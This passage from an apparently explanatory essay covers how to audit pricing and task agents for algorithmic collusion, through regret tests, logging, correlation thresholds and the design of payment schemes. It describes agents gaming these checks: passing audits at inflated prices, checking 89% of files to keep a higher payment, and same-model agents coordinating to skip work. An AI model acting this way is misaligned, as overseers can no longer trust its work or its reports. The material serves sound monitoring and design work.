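Here c is the seller's cost per unit, π^t is the distribution from which it draws its price in round t, and x^t(p) is the demand it would face at price p. The rule σ replaces each price with another. To compute the maximum, the auditor finds the most profitable replacement for each price separately and adds up the gains. If calibrated regret goes to zero for every seller, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game, an outcome that Hartline and colleagues treat as competitive.

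Ordinary regret would miss some collusion. In one of their examples, seller 1 can recognize buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the price seller 2 always charges. No single price would earn seller 1 more, so it has no ordinary regret. But it would earn about 0.013 more per round by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and calibrated regret includes that gain.

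In each round, the seller must log the distribution of prices, the price drawn from it, and the demand at that price. To estimate demand at other prices, the auditor divides each observed sale by the probability of the price that produced it. A sale at a price with a 10% chance counts as ten sales, and the estimate for every other price is zero in that round. These estimates are correct on average. If the auditor knows only a range for the seller's cost, it uses the cost that gives the lowest regret. The auditor then adds a margin for sampling error to the regret, and the seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is the target regret.

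With k price levels, a highest price of p̄ and a probability of at least π for every price, the test needs

$$T\ \ge\ 2\ln\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\Big(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\Big)^2\Big(\frac1{\pi}+1\Big)^2$$

rounds. A seller whose true regret is at most r then passes with probability at least 1 − α. One whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with the same probability. For ten prices up to 1, each with a probability of at least 2%, r = 0.05 and α = 5%, the formula gives about 1.7 billion rounds. This is a worst-case bound, but it limits the formal guarantee to markets with enormous numbers of transactions.

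*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that sellers try every price. If a seller never charges 0.55 but sometimes charges 0.50, the auditor assumes that demand at 0.55 would be as high as at 0.50. Since raising a price doesn't increase demand, this assumption can't understate the seller's regret. If a pricing algorithm changes slowly enough, the auditor can also estimate its price distributions from the prices it charges.

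Failing the audit isn't proof of collusion, because a seller that optimizes badly also has high regret.

### High prices that pass

A seller can also pass an audit while charging too much. Hartline, Wang and Zhang simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 of the most profitable equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only 0.003 if the auditor allowed for a cost of 0.3, so it would then pass with a threshold of 0.006. The remedy is better evidence about costs, and the researchers suggest that suppliers of pricing software could log the costs sellers enter.

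These figures leave out the margin for sampling error. The simulation ran for a million rounds, and at 95% confidence the published formula gives a margin of about 150. The full test would therefore fail every seller in this market, competitive or not.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that if one seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the other then chooses even a moderately profitable strategy, prices end up within a constant factor of the monopoly price. The second seller doesn't need to threaten or even observe the first.

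For example, suppose production is free, the buyer will pay up to 1, and the seller with the lower price gets the sale. The second seller sets its price at random so that the chance of it being at least p is 0.37/p, for any p from 0.37 to 1. The learner then earns about 0.37 from any price in that range, and a small change in the odds makes a price just below 1 its best choice. The second seller wins the remaining sales and also earns about 0.37 per round, so the buyer pays 0.74 on average. The learner has almost no regret, but the second seller has a lot because it could undercut the learner every time and earn nearly 1. An audit would catch this if it covered both sellers, but not if it covered only the learner.

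Auditing each agent separately can miss harm that arises from correlations between their actions. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models bid in auctions, each under three prompts. After controlling for everything an auditor could observe about the orders, they found a correlation of 0.053 between bids from two copies of the same model, compared with 0.0001 between different models. They recommend counting independent decision-makers. In data from one cryptocurrency market, grouping 40 bidding identities by operator reduced the count to 23 and more than tripled a standard index of market concentration. A designer should likewise not count ten agents that run on one model as ten independent participants.

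An auditor who can query the agents can learn more than one who only has a log of past prices. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, freeze the pricing policies and map how each situation would lead to the next. Schemes that reward high prices and punish undercutting leave recognizable patterns in this map, such as many paths that pass through one point. For policies learned by Q-learning, two measures of these patterns correlated strongly with a standard index of collusive profit. An auditor has to repeat the analysis whenever the agents learn something new.

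### What to record and when to act

For each round, the log should include the version of the scheme, the model and prompt behind each agent, the actions, the payments and, if the agents can supply them, the probabilities of their actions. It should also record what each agent could observe. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that when sellers update prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on the information the algorithms use to set prices. These records don't measure the true objective, so people also need to inspect a random sample of the finished work.

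| Signal | Example in the checking scheme | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Rising deviation gain | A newly trained agent gains 0.3 per file by skipping | Re-estimate payoffs and repeat the equilibrium check |
| Gap between reward and true objective | Paid checks rise by 20%, but inspectors find as many errors as before | Inspect paid checks for files that agents approved unread |
| Correlated changes in behaviour | Both agents start skipping the same files in the same week | Look for a shared model, prompt or channel, and test the agents together |
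| Payments for outcomes meant to be rare | Payments for checking alone rise from almost none to half of all rounds | Look for turn-taking, or for a partner that has stopped checking |

A planned change, such as a new model, a longer memory or more agents, should trigger the relevant checks before it takes effect.

The threshold for flagging correlated behaviour should be based on data from a period when the agents behaved acceptably. If two agents each skip 10% of 1,000 files independently, they should both skip about 10 of the same files, and the chance of 25 or more is below one in 10,000. But honest agents may skip the same files more often than this because those files look easy. In Xu and colleagues' market data, ordinary bidders were so strongly correlated that keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% required a correlation threshold of 0.50 to 0.81, depending on how the researchers cleaned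 the data.

Long averages can hide a recent change. An agent with no regret for 900 rounds and a regret of 0.5 per round for the next 100 has an average of 0.05, so a monitor should also examine recent rounds separately. Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the results are independent. Lowering the weekly rate to about 0.1% keeps the yearly chance near 5%, but makes small violations harder to detect. Hartline, Long and Zhang leave open how to run their audit continuously, without fixing the number of rounds in advance.

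Most signals justify a new check, not an immediate shutdown. Suspending the scheme makes sense when the possible harm is irreversible, or when the record proves a violation, as in the two auctions above. The operator then needs a simple fallback that it has already tested, such as a flat payment with a comfortable margin. The operator should also set the thresholds before deployment, because otherwise it can choose ones that the scheme happens to meet.

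### Fixed and continually updated schemes

Evidence about a fixed scheme accumulates, but the scheme can't adapt when payoffs drift. A designer that keeps updating the scheme can adapt it, but each new version starts with little evidence behind it, and agents gain a reason to influence the next one.

Verifying each version of a payment scheme separately doesn't verify the process that produces the versions. Suppose the designer starts with a flat payment of 2.5 per check and lowers an agent's payment by 0.1, down to a minimum of 2.1, after every week in which that agent checks more than 90% of its files. With the original payoffs, an agent that checks every file gains 0.5 per file over skipping in the first week, but only 0.1 from the fifth week on. An agent that checks 89% keeps the payment of 2.5 and gains an average of 0.445 per file indefinitely. Checking is strictly dominant in every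 weekly version, so each would pass an equilibrium check, but a patient agent still leaves 11% of its files unchecked.

The designer can exploit the agents too. Many learners, including those that use multiplicative weights, judge an action by its total past payoff, so they adapt slowly after a change. In an example from Hartline, a leader can earn at most 0 per round by committing to one strategy, but about 1 per round by playing one action for the first half of the game and another for the second, because the learner keeps responding to payoffs that no longer apply. Learners with no swap regret prevent this in simple games where everyone knows the payoffs. A designer that optimizes its updates against slow learners may find the same trick, and its results could collapse when someone deploys faster learners.

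One compromise is to let the designer update only a few numbers, within limits that the verifier has already checked, and to hold each version fixed long enough to test it. The verifier also needs to check the incentives that the update rule creates. In the example above, the designer could base each agent's payment on how often the *other* agents check files, so that an agent could no longer protect its own payment by skipping them. This works only while the agents act independently. If they coordinate, or run on the same model and all learn to skip files, each agent keeps the others' payments high.
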